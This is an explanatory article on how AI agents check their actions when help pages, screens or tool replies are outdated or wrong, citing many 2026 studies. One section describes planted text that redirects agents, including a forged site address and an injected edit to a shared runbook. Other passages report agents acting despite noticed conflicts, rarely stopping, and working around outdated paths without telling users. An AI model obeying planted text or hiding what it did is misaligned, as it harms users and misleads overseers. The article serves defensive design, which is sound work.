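| At the end of the procedure | Her account lists no registered device, and her next sign-in starts with a request to register one |

The button is there, so the agent clicks it. A dialog appears with the text "Reset two-factor authentication for 214 employees?" Since the help page was written, the developers have turned Security into a company-wide page that opens from every account. The button's label hasn't changed, so the element test passed. The generic expectation of a new dialog would have been met too. The agent's own prediction fails because the dialog doesn't name Dana, so the agent clicks Cancel and looks for the setting that applies to one person.

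The mistake was harmless because the button opened a dialog first. If the button had acted immediately, the agent would have discovered the problem after resetting 214 accounts. The help page assumes that the reader has the right employee's account open, so the agent could have avoided the click by first checking that the Security page showed Dana's name as well as the button. Preconditions like this take more thought than looking for a label, but they are the only part of the test that can prevent a wrong action.

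Now suppose the dialog does name Dana. The agent confirms, and the message "Reset complete" appears. This shows only that the software accepted the request. The postcondition concerns Dana's account, so the agent opens her list of devices and finds it empty. It can't check the rest of the postcondition until she signs in, so it should report that the list is empty and that nobody has tested the new registration yet.

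In a crowded interface, an agent may overlook a small change between two screens. *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) describes a method that draws numbered red boxes around the regions that changed, then has a model compare the screenshots from before and after the action. The model also gets a written description of the changes and an instruction to treat it as "ABSOLUTE GROUND TRUTH". The boxes and description probably make small changes easier to notice, but because of the instruction, an error in the description can override what is visible in the screenshots.

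### Tool calls that time out

Agents that call tools instead of clicking also need to check results, particularly when a call ends without a clear answer. Suppose a runbook tells the agent to send a customer a welcome message and to repeat the command if it fails. The agent sends the request and the server sends the message, but the connection drops before the server's reply arrives. The agent gets a timeout error even though the action succeeded, which is the reverse of a silent failure. If it repeats the command, the customer gets two messages.

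*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a program that checks the postcondition before retrying a call. After an unclear reply, the program waits briefly and then reads the system's state without changing it. If the intended result is present, it reports success. If the result is definitely absent, it repeats the call. If the state is inconclusive, it waits and checks again, up to a limit.

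The check must cover the whole postcondition. In one task, the agent records an invoice in a table. Checking that a new row exists isn't enough, because the tool may have created the row and then failed before filling it in. The program therefore also checks that the row has the right invoice number and amount. A developer has to write these conditions for each kind of action, because the program can't derive them from the tool call.

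Each call also carries an idempotency key, a code that identifies the operation. A server that supports these keys performs the operation only once, even if it receives the same key twice. If the server doesn't support them, checking first still prevents most duplicates, but a delayed request can arrive just after the check and cause one.

The researchers tested the program in a simulator with two tasks, recording an invoice and activating a customer's account. At each of three fault levels, a small Gemini model performed each task 25 times with the program and 25 times without it, for 300 runs in total. At the highest level, 35% of calls timed out after the server had received them. The baseline agent was told to retry failed calls without checking.

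| Runs with a duplicated action | Low fault level | Medium fault level | High fault level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activating a customer, blind retry | 20% | 44% | 72% |
| Activating a customer, check before retry | 0% | 16% | 20% |
| Recording an invoice, blind retry | 32% | 52% | 76% |
| Recording an invoice, check before retry | 0% | 16% | 20% |

Mansoor and colleagues describe the reduction as significant in every setting, but their results don't support this for activating a customer at the low and medium levels, where the p-values are 0.0502 and 0.0622. The reduction appears in all six comparisons and is large at the high level. The baseline favors the program, though, because a capable agent without such instructions might sometimes check before retrying.

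At the high fault level, the success rate for customer activations rose from 64% to 100%. Of those successful runs, 20% still contained a duplicated action, so a duplicate evidently didn't always count as a failure. For invoices, the baseline already succeeded in 96% of runs, even though 76% of its runs contained a duplicate.

In a separate comparison on activating customers, one agent checked the result after an unclear reply but never retried. It completed about 80% of runs, compared with 72% for the agent that checked and then retried, and 58% for the one that retried without checking. It also produced the fewest duplicates. The gap between the two agents that checked could easily be chance in a test of this size, but the result suggests that most of the benefit comes from the check. When an action could cause serious problems if repeated, an agent can reasonably check once, report what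 it found, and leave the retry to a person.

The program still allowed duplicates in a fifth of the runs at the high fault level. One likely reason is that the simulator, like many real databases, sometimes showed changes late. After sending a message, the program could read a record that didn't show it yet, treat the action as failed, and send the message again.

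## When the observed state is itself old, incomplete or planted

An agent's observations can be wrong, just as documents can, but every check described so far compares a document with an observation and treats the observation as correct. The agent may be relying on an earlier reading, the system may change before the agent acts, the screen may show only part of the state, or someone may have planted text to redirect the agent.

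### Remembering instead of looking

In June 2026, Fortune reported on research at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, into agents that lose track of the system they are working on. Lichtenberg (2026) wrote in *‘We may be flying blind’* that agents left to reason for too long form assumptions that diverge from reality, and that they drift further the longer they reason. The headline quotation comes from Anoop Deoras, a director at AWS, who was talking more generally about agents that companies deploy without proper guardrails.

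In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) write that a model that reasons for too long begins to assume things about its environment instead of verifying them, and may then skip checks. They analysed about 154,000 runs, but where they describe this failure, they don't say how often it occurred or relate it to the length of the reasoning. Their remedy is to prompt the model to reason just enough to choose its next action and then gather evidence. A target such as "make 50+ tool calls" helped Claude models, but Gemini and Grok models often made empty calls to reach it, so the researchers gave those models only general encouragement to use tools.

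An agent can also read a file properly and then rely on that reading after the file has changed. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, give the example of an online shop's settings file. The agent reads that orders of 100 or more qualify for free shipping, and someone then lowers the threshold to 50. When a user asks about an order of 60, the agent answers from its earlier reading that shipping isn't free. The researchers define a stale observation as follows:

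$$\text{stale}(o_i, j) \iff o_i \in C^j \ \land\ o_i \neq \text{read}_j(R)$$

An observation $o_i$ is stale at step $j$ if it is still in the agent's context $C^j$ but reading the same resource $R$ again would return something different.

One study tested three models on 40 questions that the agents had to answer from files. Each agent first read a file containing a false fact, and the test program then immediately restored the correct one. All three models answered every question correctly when the files didn't change.

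| What the harness did after the file changed | Claude Sonnet 5, correct answers | GLM 5.2, correct answers | DeepSeek V4 Pro, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Added a note that the file had changed | 26 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| Blocked the answer until the agent had viewed the change | 36 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Corrected or removed the old reading | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

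The note helped mainly when it led the agent to read the file again. GLM was right in 17 of the 18 tasks where it reread the file and in 6 of the 22 where it didn't. The perfect scores came from Concord, the researchers' own program, which edits the agent's context directly. It only detects changes made through one editing tool, and it doesn't correct a plan or summary that the agent has already written from the old version of the file.

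In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026), refreshing stale observations raised the success rate by 13.85 percentage points on 65 tasks. A refresh with its content removed raised it by 10.77 points, and the difference between the two could be due to chance. Part of the benefit may therefore come from interrupting the agent, regardless of what the new observation contains.

A fresh reading also doesn't help if the agent ignores it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) ran agents in an environment whose documentation described a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". Agents saw the description in over 90% of attempts but used the command in fewer than 7%. Some may have avoided it because it looked like cheating, but the researchers conclude that agents use the environment to fetch what they expect and rarely change their strategy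 when they find something else. An agent that expects a help page to be right may likewise ignore a screen that contradicts it.

### When the state changes between looking and acting

Even a fresh reading is slightly old by the time the agent acts on it. Programmers call this the time-of-check to time-of-use problem. A program checks that something is true, the system changes, and the program then acts as if nothing had happened. Agents are especially exposed because a language model can take several seconds to choose an action:

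| | 0 seconds | 6 seconds | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Page** | Shows a "Continue" button | Opens a dialog with a "Subscribe" button in the same place | Receives a click on "Subscribe" |
| **Agent** | Takes a screenshot | Is still choosing an action | Clicks where "Continue" was |

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first study of the problem in language-model agents. It covered 66 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office software. In 56 of them, one tool call read something that a later call relied on still being true. One remedy tested was to fuse the two calls into one, which removes the model's processing time between them. In the messaging software, this shortened the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. But fusing calls works only if the system can identify which calls depend on each other, and the study's automatic detector found at most a quarter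 of the vulnerable sequences. All the defences combined reduced the share of runs containing the problem only from 12% to 8%.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source agents on nine constructed web pages and five real websites. All ten failed when a value such as a price changed before they acted. In one case the agent had to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the agent was deciding. Seven of the ten also failed when something on the page moved. The other three identified their target as an element of the page rather than by its screen position, which protected them just as quoted text protected Althoubi's file edits.

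Adding a warning about page changes to one agent's prompt made no measurable difference. A program that recorded changes to the page while the agent was planning, and cancelled the action if it found any, prevented mistakes caused by those changes in all 14 cases. However, the program stops and alerts the user, so this result doesn't show that the agent completed its tasks. A harmless change, such as a new advertisement, can also trigger it. About 0.13 seconds still passed between the last check and the click, because browsers have no way to combine the two. An action that the agent can't undo, such as a deletion, therefore needs another check immediately before it.

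There is little evidence on this problem. The July 2026 review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* lists only these two papers on it.

### Four clocks for a single action

Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, argue that an agent's response time doesn't explain why an action failed. They record the times of four events:

- **E**, when the environment changes
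- **O**, when an observation reaches the agent's control program
- **D**, when the decision becomes final
- **A**, when the application receives the action

Two clicks can take equally long and fail for different reasons. The evidence of a change may disappear before the agent observes it (a missed event). The agent may decide from an old screenshot although a newer one has arrived (a stale decision). The screen may change after the decision but before the click arrives (an invalidated action), or the click may arrive after the opportunity has closed (a late action). Each failure needs a different remedy. For example, taking more screenshots doesn't help if the agent can't use them to change a decision already under way.

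Their test environment, ChronotopeGym, has five tasks. The agent has to click a notification before it disappears, click a moving balloon, type a verification code that expires, click a button that a banner pushes down the page, or follow a trading signal that reverses. Each task has three versions. In Paused, the screen doesn't change while the agent thinks. In Replay, the agent sees the screen change, but an action that was right at the start still counts. In Live, the action has to be right when the application receives it. A drop in performance from Replay to Live shows the effect of the task moving on rather than of distracting new images.

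An agent using Qwen3.8-27B clicked the notification in every Paused and Replay trial but never in a Live trial, because it took 5.3 seconds and the notification disappeared after 4. Success also fell from 100% to 0% with the balloon and the trading signal, even though the agent met the deadline, because it clicked where the balloon had been or followed a signal that had since reversed.

Chen and Wang's method, Chronotope, keeps observing the screen while the model works. Just before the decision becomes final, it compares the pending action with the latest screenshot. It then keeps the action, updates a detail such as the click position or the typed code, or asks the model for a new decision. The researchers compared these responses over 100 trials each:

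| Change while the model was working | Kept the action | Restarted the model | Updated the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifts at 1 pixel per second | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps once and stops | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Verification code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |

When the balloon moved at 2 pixels per second, the original click would have hit it, but restarting the model took so long that the new click missed. A slow check can therefore spoil an action that would have worked. Restarting added as much as 6.1 seconds, while an update took about a thousandth of a second.

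The last two rows are more relevant to written procedures, because a settings page usually changes once and then stays the same. In those rows, restarting the model worked almost every time. An agent following a help page usually has time to look again, and fast updates matter mainly on screens that keep changing. Updating also keeps the original choice of action, so it can't help when that choice is wrong. The reversed trading signal required a new decision, and so would a button that has moved and now resets the whole company's accounts.

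Chronotope's median response time was also 85.5% lower than that of Agent S3, an existing control program, on the same 27-billion-parameter model. When the notification stayed up for 8 seconds, Chronotope succeeded in every trial and Agent S3 in none. With 16 seconds, Chronotope again succeeded in every trial and Agent S3 in 88%. Most of the time saved came from having the model generate less text. However, the researchers had to write separate update routines for each task, so another application would need its own. All five tasks were also small and built to expose timing failures.

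### What the screen leaves out

A screen can be up to date and still not show what the agent needs. Suppose the agent opens Settings to reset Dana's two-factor authentication and finds no item called Security. The screen would look the same whether the help page was outdated, the agent's account lacked permission to see the item, the company's subscription plan didn't include it, or the item was inside a collapsed menu.

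Seeing a menu item is good evidence that it exists, but not seeing it is evidence of an outdated page only to the extent that the agent would have seen it if the page were current. Suppose the agent starts out thinking the page is equally likely to be current or outdated, and that an outdated page always means a missing item. If 40% of accounts can't see the item even when the page is current, its absence raises the probability that the page is outdated from 50% to only about 71% (1 ÷ 1.4). If the agent has confirmed that it is an administrator on the right plan and has opened every menu, the chance of missing the item on a current page might fall from 40% to 5%. Its absence would then raise the probability that the page is outdated to about 95%.

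Agents do confuse such causes. *STT-Arena* (2026), a test of agents in changing environments, describes an agent that mistook a regulatory restriction for a technical fault and so tried the wrong way to recover.

The harness can also hide part of the state by shortening what it returns. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) examined three collections of runs by coding agents. The harness clipped file contents at least once in 203 of 500 CoderForge runs and in 20,839 of 67,074 OpenHands runs. In the OpenHands runs, about half of the clipped views were of files the agent later changed. This doesn't show that clipping caused mistakes, because harder tasks may also involve more and longer files. But an agent that looks for a documented function in a clipped file can easily conclude that the developers have deleted it. Searching the whole file for the function's name avoids this. For long command output,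 Gupta and colleagues cut out the middle and keep the beginning and end, because test results usually come last.

### Planted text and the ranking dilemma

Web pages, emails and shared files can contain text written to redirect an agent, and the agent reads it with the same tools it uses for everything else. A harness can label such text as untrusted, but the label helps only if the model acts on it. *AgentSecBench* (2026) points out that the model still computes its output from trusted and untrusted text together.

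Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output for this reason. Ranking documents above observations limits the influence of planted text, but stale lines then go uncorrected, as they mostly did in Xu and Wu's experiment. An agent that uses the opposite ranking can correct a stale line, but anyone who can put text on a page can influence what it does. Even Xu and Wu's added sentence carries this risk, because it lets existing code override the team's instructions, and some of that code may come from outside contributors.

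One proposal is to let observations correct the agent's beliefs about facts but not set its goals. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) quotes a version of this rule from the AIRGuard system: "untrusted resources may inform reasoning, but they must not authorize side effects". *IH-Benchmark* (2026) similarly distinguishes content that a tool supplies for a task from authority that someone has delegated to it. An agent should obey a refusal from its company's permission checker because the company gave the checker that role, but a document that merely claims to contain the checker's decision has no such authority.

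The rule works well for some of the earlier conflicts. If an old module logs customers' email addresses, that is a fact about the code, and it doesn't change the team's ban on logging them. The rule helps less with "Use print() for progress messages", because the agent still has to work out whether that line is a rule or a description.

### A deprecated command

The distinction is harder to apply to an error message, which can contain both a fact and a command. Suppose a user asks an agent to update the company's test website and leave the public one alone. The agent runs the runbook's command, `sitectl deploy test`, and gets the reply "deploy is deprecated. Use publish --all instead."

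The first sentence is a factual claim that the agent can check in the program's help text. The second is worded as a command but amounts to another factual claim, that `publish --all` now does the job of `deploy`. Neither changes the goal the user set. The runbook's command was only a means to that goal, so the agent may replace it if both claims are true.

In this example, the help text shows that `publish --all` updates every website, including the public one, while `publish test` updates only the test site. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) allows a lower-ranked source to fill in what a higher-ranked one leaves open, but not to authorise what the higher one forbids. The user left the choice of command open but ruled out touching the public site, so the agent may run `publish test` but not the command in the message. It should first check whether the test site has already been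 updated, because programs often print a deprecation notice and still carry out the old command.

The source of the message also matters. The team already trusts `sitectl` enough to run it, so relying on its output about its own options adds little risk. The same sentence in a web page or a log file deserves much less trust, although the harness may return all three as plain text. Running the installed program's help command is a simple way to tell them apart.

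However, the rule has a gap, because *Standing, Not Truth* points out that defences against planted text look for an instruction, and a false statement of fact doesn't contain one. If an agent believes the statement, it can do harm while pursuing the goal its user set. Similarly, *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) found that agents often damaged correct work by trying to repair falsely reported faults. A safeguard based on a live signal reduced the harm by 74%.

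Some facts determine what the user's goal refers to. If someone plants a note that lists the public website's address as the test site's, an agent asked to publish to the test site can publish to the public one without detecting the mistake. The agent should take the address from a source that outsiders can't edit, such as the project's deployment settings.

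## What to do when the document and the screen disagree

When an agent reaches the instruction "Click Export" on a help page and finds no such button, the page may be out of date. The screen may also be showing only part of the product, or the agent may have skipped an earlier instruction, such as opening a report. The right response depends on the cause, so the agent should look for the cause before trying a different button.

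| Possible cause | Quick test | Response if the test confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misread or skipped a step | Reread the page from the beginning, compare it with the log of actions, and check that each earlier step had its effect | Return to the step that went wrong |
| The observation is misleading | Read the screen again, scroll, open collapsed menus and check the account's role | Continue from the fuller view |
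| The document is wrong | Compare the version or date on the page with the installed version, then look for the control elsewhere in the product | Find another control, look for newer documentation, ask or stop |

The agent should test possible explanations for the disagreement without changing anything in the product. It should check its own work first, because the log of its actions is already in its context. It should conclude that the document is wrong only after checking the other explanations. A difference in version isn't enough evidence, because many instructions stay correct after an upgrade.

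Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Science CUA*, automated a similar diagnosis. Their system, ScienceCUA, turns manuals for scientific software into short notes for agents. When an agent fails a practice task, a model decides whether the agent had trouble seeing or operating the interface, an existing note was wrong or incomplete, or the notes left something out. If the agent had trouble with the interface, the system doesn't change the notes. Without that rule, one badly aimed click could lead the system to "correct" a note that was right.

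### Failing with the right document

Agents often fail even when the document is correct. *DocOS* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 817 tasks in 20 desktop applications, with each task based on a page of official documentation. The agents worked under three conditions: without the documentation, with whatever they could find in a web browser, and with the correct page supplied.

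The best agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, completed 16.7% of tasks without documentation, 17.3% when it searched for documentation itself, and 18.0% when given the correct page. The other five completed between 2.1% and 12.0% when given the correct page. Finding the page didn't help much either, as Qwen3-VL-8B reached the correct page in 42.2% of tasks but completed only 4.2%.

In a sample of the failures, Liu and colleagues found that some agents opened the right part of the application but never changed the setting. Others skipped a precondition, such as entering Edit Mode, so the later steps had no effect. An agent that skips a step might well conclude that the document is out of date, because the screen no longer matches it. Comparing the agent's log with the document would reveal the missing step.

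All six were small open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and current frontier models would probably do much better. The benchmark also doesn't measure how agents cope with stale help pages, because the researchers removed tasks that people couldn't carry out and documents that were unstable or didn't fit the task. It does show that a weak agent's failure is poor evidence against a document, since an agent that fails more than 80% of the time with correct instructions would probably fail whether or not the instructions were correct.

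### Five actions in Celestia

In a case that Li and colleagues describe, the document really was outdated. The task was to make Celestia, an astronomy program, show the orbits of dwarf planets but not those of moons. The agent's notes came from a guide to version 1.6.1, where the orbit checkboxes are in a window called View Options. The computer had version 1.7.0, which has no View Options entry in its Display or View menu. That version has separate checkboxes for dwarf planets and moons in a toolbar drop-down marked O, which was visible from the start.

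The agent, which ran on Grok-4.6, took five actions:

1. It opened the Display menu to look for View Options.
2. It didn't find the entry, so it clicked the View menu, which failed to open.
3. It opened View with a keyboard shortcut, but View Options wasn't there either.
4. It selected an entry called Guides, which might have contained the orbit settings. This hid the toolbar.
5. It tried to bring the toolbar back.

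The run ended there, with the orbit settings unchanged. The agent mentioned the O drop-down only in its final response.

The first action was reasonable, since the notes were the agent's best lead. Once the Display menu turned out to have no View Options, the agent should have compared the version of the guide with that of the program. It could then have stopped looking for the old window and searched the screen for anything to do with orbits. Instead it kept looking for the same entry in other menus. Selecting Guides was also a mistake, because it changed the display and hid the one control the agent needed. An agent that is only looking for something should open menus and read them, and leave unfamiliar settings alone.

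This was a single run chosen to illustrate the problem, and the old guide was more useful overall. Grok-4.6 succeeded in 36.4% of all the Celestia tasks in the test without notes and 48.5% with notes made from the guide. By contrast, the outdated recordings in REBASE did harm, perhaps because every update in that test had changed the recorded path, while much of the Celestia guide presumably still applied. An agent that finds one wrong line in a guide therefore shouldn't discard the rest.

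### Searching for a newer procedure

The Celestia agent didn't need new documentation, because the right control was on the screen. If no visible control fits, a current tutorial may supply the missing step. In *Knowing When to Stop, Recover, and Search*, Han, Tu and colleagues (2026) built this option into VLAA-GUI, the desktop framework with the table of expected results described earlier. When the agent is unsure how to proceed, it can send a "how to" question to a second model with web search. That model returns a short tutorial as plain text, so the agent doesn't have to operate a browser.

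In one task, the agent had to make the slide numbers in a presentation red. It changed the colour on a master slide, the template that controls the look of other slides, and declared the task finished. A separate model checked the screen and rejected the claim because the number was still grey. The agent then searched and found a tutorial with advice to repeat the change on every master slide if the presentation had several. It found a second master slide and changed that too. The checker rejected the result again because the agent hadn't saved the file.

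Han and colleagues measured the value of searching by removing it:

| Test and model | Limit on actions | Success with search | Success without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (Linux), Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 71.7% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (Linux), Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 68.8% | 65.8% |
| WindowsAgentArena, Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 60.4% | 49.4% |
| WindowsAgentArena, Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 61.0% | 53.9% |

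The gain for Sonnet is about 6 of 361 tasks and could easily be chance. The 11-point gain on Windows is about 17 of 154 tasks, which is harder to attribute to chance. On Windows, search helped more when the agent was allowed fewer actions, as one would expect if a tutorial reduces its need to explore.

These tests weren't designed to give agents wrong documents, so they don't measure how well search corrects an outdated procedure. A web search can also return another outdated tutorial, and a plain-text summary may omit the tutorial's date and version. The agent should put the installed version in its question and ask which version the answer applies to.

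VLAA-GUI also has a component that interrupts a stuck agent. If the agent repeats an action twice with no visible effect, it has to try another kind of input, such as a keyboard shortcut. If the same screen comes up three times, it has to change its whole approach, for example by editing a file with a program instead of using the menus. A separate model also reviews the recent actions and can trigger a change. The two counting rules might not have helped in Celestia, because the agent kept trying slightly different things. A new approach can also have different effects from the old one, so the agent needs to check it as carefully as it would check a different button.

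### How rarely agents stop

If the agent finds neither a suitable control nor better documentation, it should ask or stop. Asking is better when someone can answer and the agent has a specific question, such as "The documentation lists Archive, but I can only find Delete. Do you want to keep these records?" An agent working overnight may have to stop and include the question in its final report.

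Agents handle such disagreements badly unless someone prompts them. In *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (September 2026), Huang, Ju and colleagues tested what they call conflict-aware termination, in which an agent stops when it can't sensibly carry out an instruction. Some instructions contradicted themselves, such as a request to save a file by clicking a delete button. Others conflicted with the screen, such as a request to click the red button when every button was blue.

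The study used 2,364 ordinary instructions and screenshots from existing collections, most or all of them for phones. Language models rewrote some instructions to create 1,122 internal conflicts and 1,174 conflicts with the screen, and people checked the results. In the main test, each agent saw one screenshot and chose its next action. If there was a conflict, only stopping and reporting failure counted as correct.

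| Model and setting | Ordinary instructions | Internal conflicts | Conflicts with the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.2% | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5 with a feasibility prompt | 76.2% | 50.6% | 48.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.7% | 31.5% | 11.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a feasibility prompt | 67.2% | 58.5% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.4% | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B with a feasibility prompt | 76.6% | 47.0% | 36.6% |
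| Qwen3-VL-32B with the prompt and steering | 76.4% | 84.2% | 71.4% |

The feasibility prompt had the agent check, before acting, whether the instruction made sense and whether the screen supported it. This had almost no downside on ordinary instructions and helped some models a lot, but two agents trained specifically to operate interfaces barely improved. Some agents had mentioned the conflict in their reasoning and then acted anyway, much as Claude Code pointed out the outdated conventions in Xu and Wu's projects and still followed them.

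Steering changes the model's internal activity while it runs. The researchers recorded how this activity differs between possible and impossible instructions. If a new instruction produces activity like that of the impossible ones, their program, ConflictGuard, pushes the model towards stopping. Across five open models, the prompt and steering together raised success on conflicts from 6.9% to 58.6%, while success on ordinary instructions fell from 75.8% to 73.2%. The push has to be selective, because applying it to every instruction cut UI-TARS's success on ordinary ones from 76.8% to 29.2%. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model can use only the prompt.

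A help page usually stops matching the screen partway through a task, which is harder to handle. Huang and colleagues tested 50 tasks in which the conflict appeared only after several steps. Qwen3-VL-8B handled 2% of them correctly on its own, 12% with the prompt, and 36% with both the prompt and steering.

The benchmark's scoring rule is too strict for outdated documents. It counts any substitute action as a mistake, which makes sense when the user asks for a missing red button and only the user knows which blue one would do. But an instruction on a help page, like the runbook's deprecated command, is only a means to the user's goal. An agent that followed the scoring rule would have stopped in Celestia even though the right drop-down was on the screen. The results are good evidence that agents stop too rarely, but they don't show when an agent should stop and when it should use a different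 control.

### Wrong explanations

A troubleshooting page may include a diagnosis, such as "If the export fails, the disk is full." If that is no longer the usual cause, the agent may delete files to free up space without fixing the real fault. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested a similar situation in *MIRAGE-Bench*, using bug reports. They chose bugs that at least three of five models had already fixed, and had a language model add a plausible but wrong explanation to each report. They then let an agent investigate, froze the run when it was ready to act, and asked a range of models for the next step.

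Among the models that completed the evaluation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted the false explanation least often, in 20.3% of cases, and Qwen2.5-7B most often, in 49.3%. GPT-4o accepted it in 34.8%. These models are old. The figures are also approximate, because another model did the scoring and agreed with human judges only about three-quarters of the time across the benchmark. The evaluation stopped after one decision, so some models might have discovered the mistake if they had gone on to run the tests.

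In one real bug report, a user complained that a function gave the wrong average whenever the chosen categories included number 0. The function was ignoring the user's choice and averaging every category. An agent believed the user's explanation and wrote a special case for category 0, which left the fault in place. It could have tested the explanation by choosing categories without number 0 and checking whether the average was still wrong. Agents should test a diagnosis on a help page the same way, by looking for a result that would be different if the diagnosis were false.

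### A rule for using a different control

Agents need a rule that lets them use the new drop-down in Celestia but keeps them from clicking whatever looks closest. A reasonable rule is to use a different control only if it plainly has the same effect, meaning that it changes the same thing for the same people and the user can undo the change to the same extent. Agents should look for evidence of this in the product, such as the control's description, its help text or the options it opens, and treat a similar name only as a reason to check.

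The Celestia drop-down passes easily because its checkboxes name dwarf planets and moons, the result is visible at once, and the agent can undo it with another click.

In the earlier example, the agent can safely open the renamed menu item, "Identity and access", in place of Security, but it should be more careful with the "Remove registered devices" button inside. The old reset button also made the employee register a new phone at the next sign-in. If the new button only removes the old phone, the employee might be able to sign in with just a password. The agent should ask first unless the button's description makes it clear that the effect is the same.

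**"Archive" replaced by "Delete".** Suppose a page tells the agent to archive last year's projects, but the menu now offers only Delete. Both remove the projects from the list, but archiving keeps them, while deleted projects are eventually lost even if a recycle bin holds them for 30 days. The agent should look for Archive elsewhere and then ask. It also shouldn't freely substitute archiving for deleting, even though archiving seems safer. If a customer has asked the company to erase personal data, archiving the data leaves the request unfulfilled.

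**A missing confirmation step.** Suppose a page tells the reader to click Remove beside a device and then confirm in a dialog. The agent clicks Remove and no dialog appears. The rule doesn't cover this case, because there is no other control to judge. The agent could extend the rule to let it skip a missing step if the result of that step is already in place, as PLANEX did with the robot's boxes. It should read the list of devices before doing anything else. If the device is gone, the developers have probably removed the dialog and the step is complete. If the agent clicks Remove again without checking, it could remove a second device, because the next one may have moved up into the same position.

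Reading the list afterwards can't undo a mistake, though. As with Dana's account, the agent should make sure it has the right device before the first click and not rely on a dialog that the page describes but the agent hasn't seen.

Zhang and colleagues describe a mistake that this rule would have prevented. An agent using GPT-4o had to sort a list by a column called "Company eye", which didn't exist, and it selected "Company" instead. The two names share a word, but nothing on the screen suggested that they meant the same thing. The agent had a command for reporting that a task was impossible but didn't use it. In tests of this kind, the models that completed the evaluation treated the impossible task as possible in 41% to 65% of cases.

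Nobody has tested the rule on agents. Its weak point is the word "plainly", because the model that misread the page also has to judge whether the effect is the same. Requiring the agent to write down its evidence before it clicks would at least let someone else check that judgement. Agents that follow the rule strictly will also stop when a person would have carried on, and a team that finds this too disruptive can give them more freedom with settings that are easy to change back.

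### What to report

In the pyflow, cog and aghub tests, agents usually worked around an outdated path without telling the user. A useful report needs only a few sentences, as in this example for a successful Celestia run:

> The guide for Celestia 1.6.1 puts the orbit settings in a View Options window, but the Display and View menus in version 1.7.0 have no View Options entry. The O drop-down on the toolbar has separate checkboxes for dwarf planets and moons. After I used these, dwarf-planet orbits appear and moon orbits do not. I suggest replacing "View Options" with "the O drop-down on the toolbar" for version 1.7.0.

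This gives a maintainer the old instruction, both version numbers, the evidence and a correction to review. The second sentence names the menus the agent searched. Since a screen may show only part of a product, "no such entry in these two menus" is safer than "Celestia no longer has this window". One agent that Zhang and colleagues tested was similarly careful when it reported that a field was "not visible on the form".

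If the agent stopped, the report should also list the steps the agent completed, so the next person doesn't repeat them. The report should also include anything the agent couldn't check.

### Letting the agent edit the document

An agent that has just found a wrong line knows more about it than anyone else. If it only mentions the problem in a reply that nobody reads, the next agent will run into the same line. ScienceCUA suggests that agents can make useful repairs if the system tests each one.

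Li and colleagues had agents practise on 108 tasks. After a failure, a model could propose a new or revised note. The system then reset the software and had an agent repeat the task with that note but no record of the earlier attempts or the reason for the change. It kept the note as a candidate only if the agent succeeded. On 168 different tasks, the tested changes raised average success from 44.7% to 54.6% for Grok-4.6 and from 57.2% to 65.8% for GPT-5.5.

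About two-thirds of this gain remained when the system could revise existing notes but not add new ones. On the Celestia tasks, all of it remained, with Grok-4.6 rising from 48.5% to 63.6% through revisions alone.

The researchers could reset the software, and an automatic grader decided whether each task had succeeded. The agents also edited only their own notes, not the original guide, so a bad edit could not mislead a human reader. These conditions are hard to reproduce for a company's help pages.

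The main argument against letting an agent edit the document directly is that it can misdiagnose the mismatch. If the agent skipped a step and then "corrects" the document to fit what it saw, it leaves a false instruction for everyone. Later agents will probably follow it, as they followed the stale files in Xu and Wu's projects. The document may also be right for readers who have an older version of the software or a different role. And if an attacker plants text on a web page that gets an agent to edit a shared runbook, the attacker's instruction remains after the session ends and has the authority of the team's own document.

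For documents that other people use, the agent should propose the edit and let a person approve it. In a code repository, this can be a pull request that changes one line and includes the evidence. Reviewing the change is much less work than finding the error, but the page will stay outdated if the team never reviews the proposals. An agent can reasonably edit its own notes without approval if it can repeat the task in a copy of the software and confirm that the edited steps work. It should record which software version it tested and keep the old line for anyone still using the earlier version.

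## Before an action that cannot be undone

Most of the checks described so far rely on the agent being able to act, read the result, and undo the action if the result is wrong. This works for a bad edit to the agent's own notes, because the agent can restore the old line. But if a step emails a draft price list to every customer, the agent can find the mistake by reading the result but can't undo it.

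An action is irreversible if the agent cannot undo its effect with the means it has, or could do so only with more expense or trouble than its user would accept. This depends on the agent, because an action that one agent can reverse in a second may be permanent for another with fewer permissions.

### Emails, deletions, permissions and payments

An email cannot be taken back once someone outside can read it. A correction may limit the damage, but the recipient has still seen the first message. Some mail programs let the sender cancel a message for a few seconds before it goes out, but sending is still irreversible after that.

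An agent can undo the deletion of a database only if the backup works, and nobody knows whether an untested backup does. The agent should treat the deletion as irreversible until someone has successfully restored the backup. If only the hosting company can restore it, the agent can't undo the deletion, even though the data may survive.

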